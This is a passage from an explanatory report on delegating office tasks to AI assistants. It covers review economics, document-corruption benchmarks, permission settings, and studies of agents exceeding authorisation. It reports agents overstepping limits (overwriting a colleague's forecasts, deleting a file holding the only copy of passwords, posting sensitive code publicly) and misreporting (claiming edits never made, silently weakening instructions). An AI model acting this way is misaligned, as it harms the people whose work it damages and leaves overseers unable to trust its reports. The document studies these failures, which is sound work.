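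Still, people felt more like authors in the version where the AI could edit the document directly, so write access alone didn't take that feeling away, perhaps because they were writing too. In a delegated budget report, the manager writes only the request. In a second study by Ocampo and colleagues, with 25 people and a better editor, most enjoyed working this way, but several wanted the AI's changes marked. One ended up "not quite sure which parts were mine".

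Few people take creative pride in a table of budget variances, and the manager may be glad to hand over the task. Her ability to explain the figures when a board member asks about them could matter more, but neither study tested that.

In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the people who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about what AI would do for their pay, job security and sense of meaning. People who like delegating presumably do more of it, so this doesn't show that delegation made them optimistic. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, they were getting a lot more done, but some worried about losing the technical competence they needed to supervise the AI.

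### When does delegation pay?

Delegation is worthwhile when doing the job yourself would be a greater burden than the briefing, the review, the fee and the expected loss from missed errors combined. The expected loss is the chance that an error gets through multiplied by the loss it would cause.

The numbers below are illustrative. The manager's time is worth $60 an hour, she needs four hours to write the report herself, and a serious error in front of the board would cost the company $5,000. Briefing the assistant takes her 15 minutes, and a proper review takes 45. The chance of a serious error is 2% with the review and 6% without it.

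| | Her time | Fee | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She writes it herself | $240 | $0 | $0 | $240 |
| She delegates and reviews | $60 | $5 | $100 | $165 |
| She delegates and doesn't review | $15 | $5 | $300 | $320 |

Delegating a report and reviewing the result costs $75 less than writing it yourself. Delegating without the review looks even quicker but costs $80 more than writing it yourself.

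How much the user should do depends heavily on what an error would cost. The review costs $45 and lowers the risk by four percentage points, so it is worth doing only if an error would cost more than $1,125. A lunch rota, for example, isn't worth reviewing. If an error would cost more than $8,750, she is better off writing the report herself. That threshold generously assumes that she never makes a serious mistake by hand. If she did so 1% of the time, the threshold would double to $17,500.

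In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) argues that claims about time saved often leave out the expected loss. He imagines two analysts who delegate the same one-page brief, which would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. The second analyst spends less time but leaves the two wrong figures for someone else to deal with.

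Lijo also works out how long a sensible reviewer would keep checking. In his example, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one. Fixing it takes ten minutes before the document goes out and ten hours afterwards. Another minute of checking is worthwhile only while the chance that an error remains is above about 0.85%. A sensible reviewer stops at that point whether the assistant's drafts are wrong 2% of the time or 20%. As Lijo puts it, a better model "makes the work faster, not cleaner", at least until it is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile.

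Trusting the assistant too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. A reviewer who believes it makes a tenth of the errors it does finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner, but loses 33 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. Believing it makes ten times as many errors as it does wastes only about seven minutes.

To be 95% sure that the error rate was below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. A manager who writes four reports a year would need 88 years to do this, although a large company could pool the checks of many managers.

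This model assumes that anyone who looks long enough will find the error. The manager could have compared her report with the workbook all afternoon without finding the error in it, because the assistant had changed the workbook to match the report. She needed to check the figures against a source the assistant hadn't changed, and to know that the August revision was the right one.

The best-known measurements of review time come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test of AI on professional tasks that take an expert about seven hours on average. Reviewing a model's work took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86 on average. Lijo calculates that review alone would cap the speed-up from GPT-5 at 3.6 times, even if every output were perfect. The estimated speed-up was 1.12 to 1.39 times when experts also redid the work that failed. In its announcement, OpenAI said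 that models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure excludes review time.

Current models are much better than GPT-5, so experts would now have less to redo. But the limit that review time puts on the savings won't change much unless reviewing gets faster too. GDPval also put all the necessary material in the prompt, so its figures don't include any time an office worker would spend finding the right files or explaining which budget is current.

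### Who pays for a skipped review?

The manager doesn't necessarily pay all the costs in the table. Suppose that the employer takes the $5,000 loss. Counting only her time and the fee, she bears $65 if she reviews the report and $20 if she doesn't. Skipping the review saves her $45 and raises the total cost by $155. (If she is on a salary, her employer pays for her time as well, but she still gets 45 minutes back for other work.)

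The manager could skip the review without being lazy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same choice for programmers. A shallow review is rational "even for someone who intends to be careful" when checking takes far more effort than clicking approve and the consequences of a mistake feel remote. On the numbers above, the manager would review the report for her own sake only if she expected an error to cost her more than $1,125, for example in a lost bonus or a damaged reputation.

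*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this problem formally. An employee chooses whether to delegate and how hard to check based on what suits her best. Her employer gains more from success and loses more from failure than she does, but sees only the outcome. Employees in the model do the work themselves, delegate and check, or delegate without checking, and a small difference in how well an employee spots errors can change which of these she chooses.

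A more capable assistant can make results worse. It may be good enough that people who are poor at checking its output stop doing the work themselves, but still less reliable than they were, which leaves the employer worse off. In the theoretical model, this can happen even when nobody is biased or mistaken about the AI.

There is little evidence for the model. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with one clinician, who diagnosed 38 patient cases both alone and with AI. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time and got 15 cases completely right (39.5%), down from 17 (44.7%). The researchers present this example as a way to fit the model's parameters to data, not as a test of the model.

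An employer could reward staff for checking. In the model, this leads more people to check and fewer to deliver worse work than before, but only if the employer can observe the checking. Software can record that the manager opened the August budget, but not whether she read it.

Making the review quicker avoids that problem. Suppose the assistant listed every file it had used, with its date and any newer version, and the manager could do an equally good review in ten minutes. She would then bear costs of $30 with the review and $20 without it. She would still save $10 by skipping it, but that is much less tempting than saving $45.

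## How reliably does the assistant preserve the documents it edits?

A list of source files would help the manager check her report, but it wouldn't show whether the assistant lost anything when it edited the shared workbook. When a person retypes one cell in a spreadsheet, the other entries stay as they were. But a language model often edits a document by writing the whole thing out again, so it has to copy every part that should stay the same.

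*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) reviews research on how accurately models copy text, including a test in which the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, copied passages of contracts exactly only 56% of the time. Many of the inexact copies may have differed only by a comma or a space, but an error as small as one wrong digit can change a contract's terms.

### Making an edit and then undoing it

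Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much of a document survives repeated editing in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, came out of Microsoft Research in April. It has 310 work environments across 52 professional domains, from accounting and recipes to crystallography. Each environment contains a real document from the internet, five to ten editing tasks, and related files that the tasks don't require.

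Researchers normally score an edit by comparing it with a correct version, but writing thousands of correct versions would be expensive. Laban and colleagues instead paired every edit with its inverse. A model makes the edit, then a fresh session of the same model receives the edited files, without the original, and an instruction to reverse the edit. If both steps are perfect, the result matches the original.

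One environment uses the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The model splits the ledger into a separate file for each expense category, and a new session merges the files into one ledger in date order. Suppose the model drops a $40 refund while splitting and turns a $310 payment into $130 while merging. The result still looks like a ledger, but comparing it with the original reveals one missing entry and one wrong amount. The next task, such as converting the amounts to euros and back, then starts from the damaged version.

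The reconstruction score after k interactions is the similarity between the original document, s, and the version that comes back after k/2 of these round trips, ŝ:

RS@k(s) = sim(s, ŝ_{k/2})

A score of 100% means nothing of substance has changed. Each domain has its own program for measuring similarity. For recipes, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Rewriting 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. The researchers also tried general-purpose measures, including asking GPT-5.4 to judge the similarity, but these captured at most a quarter of the variation in the scores from the domain-specific programs. Asking a second model whether a document is intact is therefore a poor substitute for a proper comparison.

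### What was left after 20 interactions

Laban and colleagues ran 19 models through ten round trips, or 20 interactions. These are the three best models and GPT-4o, an older one:

| Model | Score after 2 | Score after 10 | Score after 20 | Runs with a loss of 10 points or more in one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
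| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The three best models lost about 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%. The researchers called a model "ready" for a domain if it still scored at least 98% at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro met this standard in 11 of the 52 domains. Python code was the only domain in which most models (17 of the 19) were ready. Models handled other kinds of document worse, including earnings statements, which are much closer to the manager's report.

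Small losses add up over 20 interactions. Claude Opus 4.6's final score of 73.1% is equivalent to a steady loss of about 1.55% per interaction (0.98445^20 ≈ 0.731). The actual loss was faster at the start and then slowed down. The model kept 94.2% after two interactions, compared with 96.9% at the steady rate. If the early pace had continued, only about 55% would have been left after 20. Most environments had fewer than ten tasks, so the later round trips often repeated edits the model had already done, which may explain some of the slowdown.

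The steady rate also poorly describes what happened to any one document. Most round trips did almost no damage, but a few lost 10 to 30 points or more at once. These large losses account for about 80% of the total loss. Half of Claude Opus 4.6's runs had no such loss. A user could therefore delegate several edits, check them carefully, find nothing wrong, and then lose a tenth of the document in the next edit.

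Longer documents were damaged more. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4% for documents of 1,000 tokens (two or three pages) and 59.9% for those of 10,000 tokens. Its final score also rose from 71.5% to 77.8% when the researchers removed irrelevant files.

Four GPT models had final scores 6 points lower on average when Laban and colleagues gave them tools for reading files, writing files and running code. GPT-5.4 lost only 3 points. With tools, the models had to take in two to five times as much text. They could have used code to change one line and leave the rest alone, but they often used the tools to write out whole files. The researchers left out tasks that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so tools had less chance to help than they would in some office work.

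### Why silent errors are worse

If the assistant changes $310 to $130 in row 140, the manager loses nothing that day, but the wrong number goes into her report and stays in the workbook, which is also the source for next quarter's report. Had the assistant failed to open the workbook, she would have noticed at once and lost a few minutes.

Better models make fewer errors, but their errors may be harder to see. In DELEGATE-52, the weaker models' errors were mostly deletions, while the strongest models mostly made errors in content they kept. A reader might notice a missing section but overlook a wrong amount, since it looks like any other amount.

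A user who delegates editing also has trouble noticing damage to a file, because she can find it only by comparing the file with an earlier copy or remembering what it used to contain. The assistant's summary may not help, since users report agents claiming edits they never made.

### How far this applies to office work

The paper attracted enough attention that the researchers published a clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and warn against treating their simple set of tools as representative of commercial products. They write that commercial products can reduce the losses with repeated checks and software built for particular kinds of file. This is plausible, but they don't report how much the losses shrink, and Microsoft sells such products.

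The tasks are also artificial, since nobody would normally split a ledger and merge it again ten times in a row. The final score covers only the document returned at the end, so a model that ignored both the edit and its inverse would get 100%, although the researchers checked that models were making genuine attempts. No user intervenes during the test, whereas a real bookkeeper who saw that the split had lost a file would fix it before asking for anything else.

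Other features make the test easier than office work. The documents in the main experiment were only about 8 to 12 pages, and each instruction stated the task completely, while the manager's one-sentence request left the assistant much more to guess.

DELEGATE-52 also tested only models, and people damage documents too. In *WordInferBench*, Ding, Park and colleagues (2026) asked nine people to reformat items in Word files by hand and scored them the same way as AI agents. The people got every required change right in 42.5% of tasks, compared with 60.2% for Claude Code running Opus 4.6. The people usually made each change correctly but forgot some. This comparison covers only the requested changes, so it doesn't show whether the people or the agent did less harm to the rest of the file.

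The 25% figure is therefore not an estimate of how much of a workbook an office assistant will damage. The more useful finding is that a good result after two edits doesn't guarantee a good one after twenty. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions (91.5% and 91.1%) but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%.

### Newer models and real Office files

Newer models have replaced the ones tested on DELEGATE-52. Scores had already been rising quickly, from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4 16 months later. There don't seem to be any published scores for models released after April 2026, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains on that test. Other researchers have since tested assistants on real Word, Excel and PowerPoint files.

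Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, gave 170 tasks to Codex, running a GPT-6 model, and to two Chinese assistants, WorkBuddy and Doubao. Each task specified what to change and what to preserve. In the 50 easy tasks, Codex made every requested change but passed only 42. It failed the other eight because a hidden sheet in each spreadsheet had become visible, which might be harmless or might show salaries to everyone who opens the file.

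The 50 hard tasks required consistent changes across a spreadsheet of at least 160,000 rows, a presentation of more than 100 slides and a report of at least about 90 pages. The assistants nearly always returned files that opened, but none passed any of the hard tasks.

Some of the files that failed may still have been useful, because a task failed if any one check failed, and some checks were too strict. In one medium task, Codex entered the exact approved figure for electricity sales and failed because the figure in the answer key was rounded. On the hard tasks, Codex's average partial score was 51 out of 100. Those tasks reused four sets of source files, and no people judged the results independently.

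Some individual mistakes are more informative than the pass rates. According to its operator, WorkBuddy replaced an AVERAGE formula with the number the formula produced. The number was correct that day but would no longer update when the data changed. In another task, WorkBuddy changed a deadline to 30 days after acceptance, as instructed, but dropped the condition that the invoice had to comply with the rules.

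Ding and colleagues also checked whether agents left the rest of a Word file unchanged when reformatting one item, such as a table or a header. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 did so in 90.6% of tasks, but Codex with GPT-5.5 did so in only 62.7%. Comparing the text or a screenshot won't catch every unintended change, according to *WordEval* (2026), another benchmark for Word editing.

Newer models can also depart from what the user asked for. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business instructions, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the instruction without mentioning it in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. The study tested drafting, so it didn't measure how often these models damage existing files. But the two Claude models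 are among the most capable available, and their capability didn't make them more faithful to the request.

### When a colleague edits the same file

The assistant overwrote the contractor tab because the tab's numbers didn't match the June budget. It could also have erased the colleague's work by accident. Suppose the assistant reads the workbook at 10:00, and at 10:05 the colleague corrects a forecast from $80,000 to $95,000. If the assistant adds a new comparison to its 10:00 copy and saves the full workbook at 10:10, the forecast goes back to $80,000.

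This is a lost update. Excel and Google Sheets can prevent it when people type into the same online file, because they merge changes as they happen. An assistant that downloads a copy, edits it and uploads the result can bypass that protection.

*REVGUARD* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks an assistant's edit before saving it. One model turns the user's instruction into a contract, which is a list of limits that software enforces, and a second model can review it. The contract records which version of the document the assistant started from, which files it may change, how many lines it may alter and which passages must remain. For an instruction to change a paper's title, the contract might allow two changed lines in one file and protect the author's name.

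The assistant then prepares its edit without saving it. Ordinary software, not a model, compares the edit with the contract and shows a preview. The software saves the edit exactly as previewed, provided nobody has changed the document in the meantime. Otherwise the assistant has to read the new version or give up. In the example, the 10:10 save would have failed, and the colleague's $95,000 figure would have stayed in the contract.

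The researchers tested this on documents in LaTeX, a plain-text format that many scientists use. They planted faults while the assistant worked, such as a deleted passage or a change by someone else, and counted how many ended up in the saved document. In the main test, the assistants completed 136 of 144 tasks and saved none of the planted faults. A larger test compared several methods:

| Method | Tasks completed | Planted faults saved |
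|---|---|---|
| Edit with no safeguards | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Git merge | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Contract | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, has a three-way merge that compares the assistant's edit and the colleague's edit with the version they both started from, and keeps both if they don't overlap. This merge completed all 36 tasks in which the only problem was that someone else had changed the document, so preventing lost updates doesn't require a new tool. The 123 faults came from the other tasks, where the assistant's version contained a change that nobody had asked for. Git merged those changes because they didn't conflict with anything.

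A contract could have protected the contractor tab only if a model had worked out from "Put together the third-quarter budget report" that the tab was off limits. A contract wouldn't have corrected the June budget, since a permitted edit can still be wrong. The contract also has to be tight enough to prevent damage but loose enough for the assistant to finish. The tests used small edits and fairly weak models, and in one of the 180 tasks with a reviewed contract, the system couldn't produce a valid contract. The results may not carry over to Excel workbooks, which aren't lines of plain text.

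A simpler solution is to stop the assistant from editing shared text. Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2026), in *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, built an editor in which AI agents could only write comments, partly because people can take edits to their text as criticism. Fourteen teams used it for a week. An agent that can only comment can't overwrite anyone's work, but somebody has to make every change by hand, so delegation saves much less time.

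### Version history and backups

OneDrive, SharePoint and Google Drive keep earlier versions of many files, so the colleague could probably get his forecasts back once he noticed they had changed. If the assistant had replaced a formula with its current value, he might not notice until the next quarter, when the number did not update.

Restoring the old version can cause another lost update. Suppose the assistant overwrites a colleague's tab on Tuesday and he discovers it on Friday, after three other people have edited the workbook. If he restores Monday's version, their changes disappear from the current version. He would do better to open Monday's version separately and copy back only his tab.

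Files on a personal computer may have no version history. SnipVote's *Claude asked to renumber pages deletes professor's syllabus, year of notes* (2026) describes the kind of loss that a separate backup would repair, though it is a weak source because it is an AI-written summary of a news story. The backup has to be somewhere the assistant can't write, or the same mistake could destroy both copies.

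The user can also have the assistant work on a copy, as Ding and colleagues did in their tests. Mistakes then don't affect the original, and comparing the two files can show changes that the assistant didn't mention. For a shared workbook, someone still has to move the good changes into the original, which a colleague may have edited in the meantime.

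## Does access to a document mean permission to change it?

A backup might restore the contractor tab, but the manager never wanted the assistant to edit it. The assistant could do so because she had connected the finance folder and her own account can edit the workbook. Editing access gives an assistant permission, meaning that the software allows it to change the document. Authorisation covers only what the user meant to allow for the task, which may be much less.

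A cleaner with a key to every office is clearly not authorised to rearrange the files on the desks. The limits are less clear to an AI assistant because its user rarely states them. The manager asked only for a budget report. If someone had checked with her, she would have let the assistant read both budgets and create a new file, but not change her colleague's forecasts.

She may not have been entitled to say yes, since the forecasts were his job. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes the same point about shared calendars, where access doesn't give anyone the authority to cancel another person's meeting. It recommends that permissions list the people affected as well as the files.

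### Claude Cowork's settings

The broadest limit in Claude Cowork is the connected folder, but neither that limit nor the prompt before permanent deletions protects an individual tab in a workbook.

Each connector tool has its own setting, which works together with one of three modes. An approval prompt asks the user to allow or deny an action before it runs, and Anthropic gives these rules for when she sees one:

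| Setting for the tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without an automated check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs unless an automated check flags the action as risky | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

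"Needs approval" is a confusing name, since a tool with that setting needs the user's approval only in Manual mode. "Always ask" is more dependable, but Anthropic is still rolling it out. It also covers only one tool at a time, so Claude may be able to get the same information through a different tool without asking.

As of November 2026, Anthropic was making Auto the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, as part of the version that merges chat and Cowork. Manual was the default on Enterprise plans, except in the Cowork side panel in Chrome. Someone who last chose Manual in a browser or app keeps it there. On Team and Enterprise plans, administrators can remove Auto mode, and an organisation can require approval in each task for connector tools that make changes. The manager might therefore see a prompt at a company with an Enterprise plan and none at a company with a Team plan,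 without choosing a mode herself.

The automated check in Auto mode looks for risks such as prompt injection or data being sent to the wrong place. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user, and after repeated blocks Claude goes back to asking about each step. But overwriting a colleague's forecasts with numbers from the same folder is neither an attack nor a leak, so the check might well allow it. Anthropic says Auto mode covers connectors, plugins, browsers and some actions like fetching websites, but doesn't mention edits to files in a connected folder.

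Anthropic says the check can miss risky actions. When a task involves money, messages sent in the user's name or important files, Anthropic advises users to watch closely and review what Claude does, or to consider Manual mode. In Skip mode, there is no automatic check, and Claude asks only about tools set to "Always ask".

### ChatGPT and Microsoft's Cowork

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings for connected apps. ChatGPT can ask before it reads or changes anything, ask only before making changes, approve low-risk actions automatically, or perform all supported actions without asking. The last option isn't in the standard account-wide menu, but it may be available for individual apps. These settings control when ChatGPT asks, but they don't change what the user's account can do in Google Drive or anywhere else.

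The second setting, "Allow read actions", comes closest to what the manager needed. The assistant could have searched both budgets freely but would have had to ask before changing the workbook. With "Allow low-risk actions", the manager might also have seen a prompt, because OpenAI lists editing and creating files as examples of actions that may need additional review. She could therefore get a prompt even for a harmless new draft.

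Microsoft's Cowork shows an approval prompt before sensitive actions, and includes the risk level if it is medium or high. The user also sees a preview of any email, Teams message or meeting. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*, the user can choose "Don't ask again" for similar actions, but only for the current conversation. Cowork can't delete files or folders in OneDrive or SharePoint.

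Microsoft is less clear about when Cowork asks about edits. One part of its application card includes modifying files among the sensitive actions, but another part lists only sending, posting and scheduling. Microsoft also promises that Cowork takes no irreversible action without explicit consent. But if the manager clicks "Don't ask again" on the first edit, she has consented to later edits she hasn't seen.

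These products can treat reading differently from writing, and sending an email differently from saving a draft, but none of their settings records that the contractor tab is somebody else's work. The manager has to say so in her request, or the assistant has to work it out.

### How often agents overstep when tempted

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested whether agents can tell what they are authorised to do. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user authorised, from sources such as news reports, online forums and research papers. For each case, they recorded the user's instruction, what counted as finishing the job, and the action that went too far. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. In one run of this task, the agent posted sensitive code in a forum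 reply from the user's account, then reported the correct fix.

The researchers turned the 44 cases into tasks and added 242 variations, which changed the setting, the consequences or the source of temptation. The resulting benchmark, AuthorizationBench, has 286 tasks, including 38 in office work and 28 in finance. They ran every task with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that supplies a model's tools and manages its context). That made 24 configurations and 6,864 runs.

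Agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

The agents completed 92.2% of the tasks, but 19.1% of the completed runs included an unauthorised action. Across the 24 configurations, task completion did not correlate with unauthorised actions. A manager who hears that a task was completed therefore can't infer that the assistant took only authorised actions.

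More reasoning didn't reliably help either. The overall rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9%, but Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%.

In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to overstep more often (23.5%) than planted malicious instructions did (17.6%). The ordinary pressures included vague instructions, and proper procedures that took more steps than an available shortcut. The manager's one-sentence request was also vague.

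Zhang and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that someone who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. Every task in their study is derived from a real case of an agent overstepping, and every task contains something that encourages the agent to do it again. Malicious instructions appear in 118 of the 286 tasks. The researchers also deliberately left the forbidden action technically possible and removed any text that warned against it. These tasks are a good way to compare agents, but they don't measure how often an agent would overstep in ordinary use.

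The test could also miss some overstepping. An AI judge looked only for the actions listed in advance for each task, so an agent that took a different unauthorised action would pass. Runs were limited to five minutes, while a real delegated task can last for hours. Nobody seems to have published a rate of overstepping for everyday office use.

### Overeager coding agents

An earlier study of programming tools, *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that stating the limits helps. The study gave agents harmless requests that they could complete without touching anything out of bounds. In one test, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of some passwords. Three of the four products tested deleted the passwords.

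The researchers wrote 76 of these scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether they stated what the user had consented to. With Claude Code running GLM-4.6, removing the statement raised the share of runs with an unauthorised action from 0.0% to 17.1%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 3.9% to 15.8%.

However, they picked those 76 scenarios by hand and treat the difference as an upper bound. In the full benchmark of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording, the files and other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. So a clear limit probably helps, but how much it helps depends a lot on the situation.

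Across about 7,500 runs, the choice of product made a bigger difference than the choice of model. OpenHands, which the researchers describe as asking before it continues, overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4–27.7% for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, so its caution doesn't seem to have hurt its performance much.

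AuthorizationBench doesn't support this seemingly strong evidence for designing the product to ask. OpenHands overstepped in 18.1% of runs in that study, barely less than the other two harnesses at 19.6% and 19.7%. The studies used different models, tasks and software versions, and it is hard to tell which of these explains the gap between their results.

Qu and colleagues tested the agents with permission checks switched off, so their figures don't apply to Claude Code with approvals on. Their automatic scoring also flagged somewhat too many runs. In a sample of 50 runs, a human judged about a quarter of the flagged ones to be fine, and all of these false alarms were in one type of scenario.

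A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless programming tasks. This is close to the 19.2% in AuthorizationBench, but the similarity means little because *SNARE* adapted its scenarios to bring out the behaviour.

### Should the assistant ask first?

If the assistant can't tell what the user meant, it could ask. In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area.

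This association doesn't show that asking prevented overstepping. Some tasks may make the need to ask more obvious and also make it easier to avoid overstepping. Many questions also came too late. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both asked something and overstepped, the first question came after the first unauthorised action.

The simulated user was also unusually helpful. It always replied, had definite preferences, and refused anything outside the original request. The manager, by contrast, was in a meeting, and people who see many approval prompts may stop reading them.

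Users complain more about agents that overstep than about agents that ask unnecessary questions. Of the 6,623 failures that Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit, 81 (1.2%) were needless requests for permission or input, 276 (4.2%) were consequential steps taken without asking, and 498 (7.5%) were work outside the task. Experienced users rated needless asking among the least serious failures, at 1.93 out of 5. The counts partly depend on how often current agents ask, though. An agent that asked before every edit would presumably attract many more complaints, and its users could respond by choosing a mode that never asks.

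Whether a question is worthwhile depends on how much it could save. Suppose that answering takes the manager a minute, which costs $1, and that redoing the colleague's forecasts would cost $3,000. Asking before overwriting them makes sense if there is more than a 1 in 3,000 chance that she would say no. If he could restore the tab for $10, the chance would have to be above 1 in 10. For a new draft that she could delete in ten seconds, asking costs more than it could ever save. (This assumes that somebody notices the overwritten tab in time to restore it.)

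When the assistant asks also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that clarifying the goal of a long task loses nearly all its value once the agent is 10% of the way through, while clarifying the inputs stays useful until about halfway. A question about which budget to use could therefore have come fairly late and still been useful. Asking permission to overwrite the tab, however, is useful at any point before the edit, but not afterwards.

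An assistant also doesn't have to stop work while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that keeps looking for the missing information after sending a question, and withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. In this model, an agent with plenty of other work to do may ask sooner, which puts more demand on the human. Searching while waiting suits a question like "Which budget is current?", because the finance team's emails may contain the answer. It is less useful for "May I overwrite this tab?", since the assistant could know every fact about the tab and still lack authorisation.

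*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates these two kinds of question. The benchmark gives a model an instruction and a proposed action, and the model must decide whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Most of the 156 scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the model to clean up generated files, and the proposed action is to move a file to the Trash in one scenario and to delete it permanently in the other.

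All ten models tested asked less often when carrying out a task with simulated tools than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Still, a model that gives sensible answers about when it would ask may not ask when doing the work.

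People don't fully agree on when an agent should ask, either. Three computer science students labelled the 156 scenarios, and all three agreed on only 79. In 12 scenarios the user hadn't requested the proposed action, but in 8 of those at least two of the students thought the model should go ahead anyway. The models were much stricter when they judged the same actions. Some users evidently want an assistant to take the initiative, and a rule against all unrequested actions would annoy them.

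### Asking only about some actions

Part of the dispute goes away if the assistant asks permission for some kinds of action and not others. Pochampally and colleagues, whose students regretted an email that OpenClaw sent without asking, propose settings such as always asking before sending an email, never asking before searching, and asking once about writing files and then remembering the answer.

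Two suggested tests are whether anyone can undo the action and whether people outside will see it. For the budget report, the assistant could read both budgets and draft a new file without asking, then ask the manager before emailing the board. The manager would answer one question instead of a dozen. That would probably be acceptable to people who dislike either interruptions or surprises.

The evidence for these two tests is weak. The email differed from the other tasks in several ways, so the study can't show whether permanence, visibility or something else made the students want control. The study also warns that if the settings become too complicated, people may choose ones that are too permissive or too strict.

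Models don't reliably apply the tests by themselves. In *DelegationBench*, models chose to act less often when an action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model, but making the result visible to other people had almost no effect. When Pochampally gave three of the models written rules for when to act and when to ask, they applied the rules with 97–100% accuracy. These cases were short and artificial, and an assistant may lose the rules when it summarises its context during a long task, but the result is still a good reason to write the limits down.

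The benchmark *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents working from incomplete instructions seldom ask for clarification when the constraints are unclear. It recommends that users say which sources an agent may open, what it may do with them and which changes need approval. Permission to look at a report should be separate from permission to alter the data behind it. This advice follows from the results, but the study didn't test whether it works.

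The two tests would also miss the edit that caused the trouble. The contractor tab was inside the company, and version history could probably restore it, so overwriting it counts as private and reversible. The assistant also needs to consider whose work it is changing. The manager could add to her request, "Put your work in a new file, and ask me before you change anything someone else maintains." The first half is easy to follow, but the second requires the assistant to know that her colleague maintains the contractor tab, which the workbook may not show.

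## Do people catch the assistant's mistakes when they review its work?

Suppose the assistant had asked before changing the workbook. During her meeting, the manager gets a message on her phone: "Allow edit to Q3 forecasts.xlsx?" She wants a budget report and the comparison has to go somewhere, so she taps "Allow". The assistant now has her approval and overwrites her colleague's tab.

The user gets another chance to catch a mistake when the report arrives, but she needs different information to review a finished document than to approve an action beforehand.

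### What the manager would need to see

To approve the edit, she needs to know exactly what will change, whose work it is and whether anyone can undo it, and she can't learn this from the file name. To review the report, she needs to know which files the assistant used, which it left out and how it produced the figures. Her approval of the edit could protect the tab, but she can't check the report at that point because it doesn't exist yet. When she reviews the report later, she could catch the wrong budget, but she can't stop an email that the assistant has already sent.

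Approval prompts often leave out information that users need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For instance, a programmer who approves "python3 setup.py" allows any code in that file to run.

Even a clear description of one action may not be enough for a user to catch a mistake. An assistant may be allowed to read a salary spreadsheet and to email the board, but not to email the salaries to the board. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four prompt designs for this kind of problem. The simplest omits the details of the action. The fullest includes those details and the rules that apply, and links the proposed action to earlier steps so that the user can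 see their combined effect.

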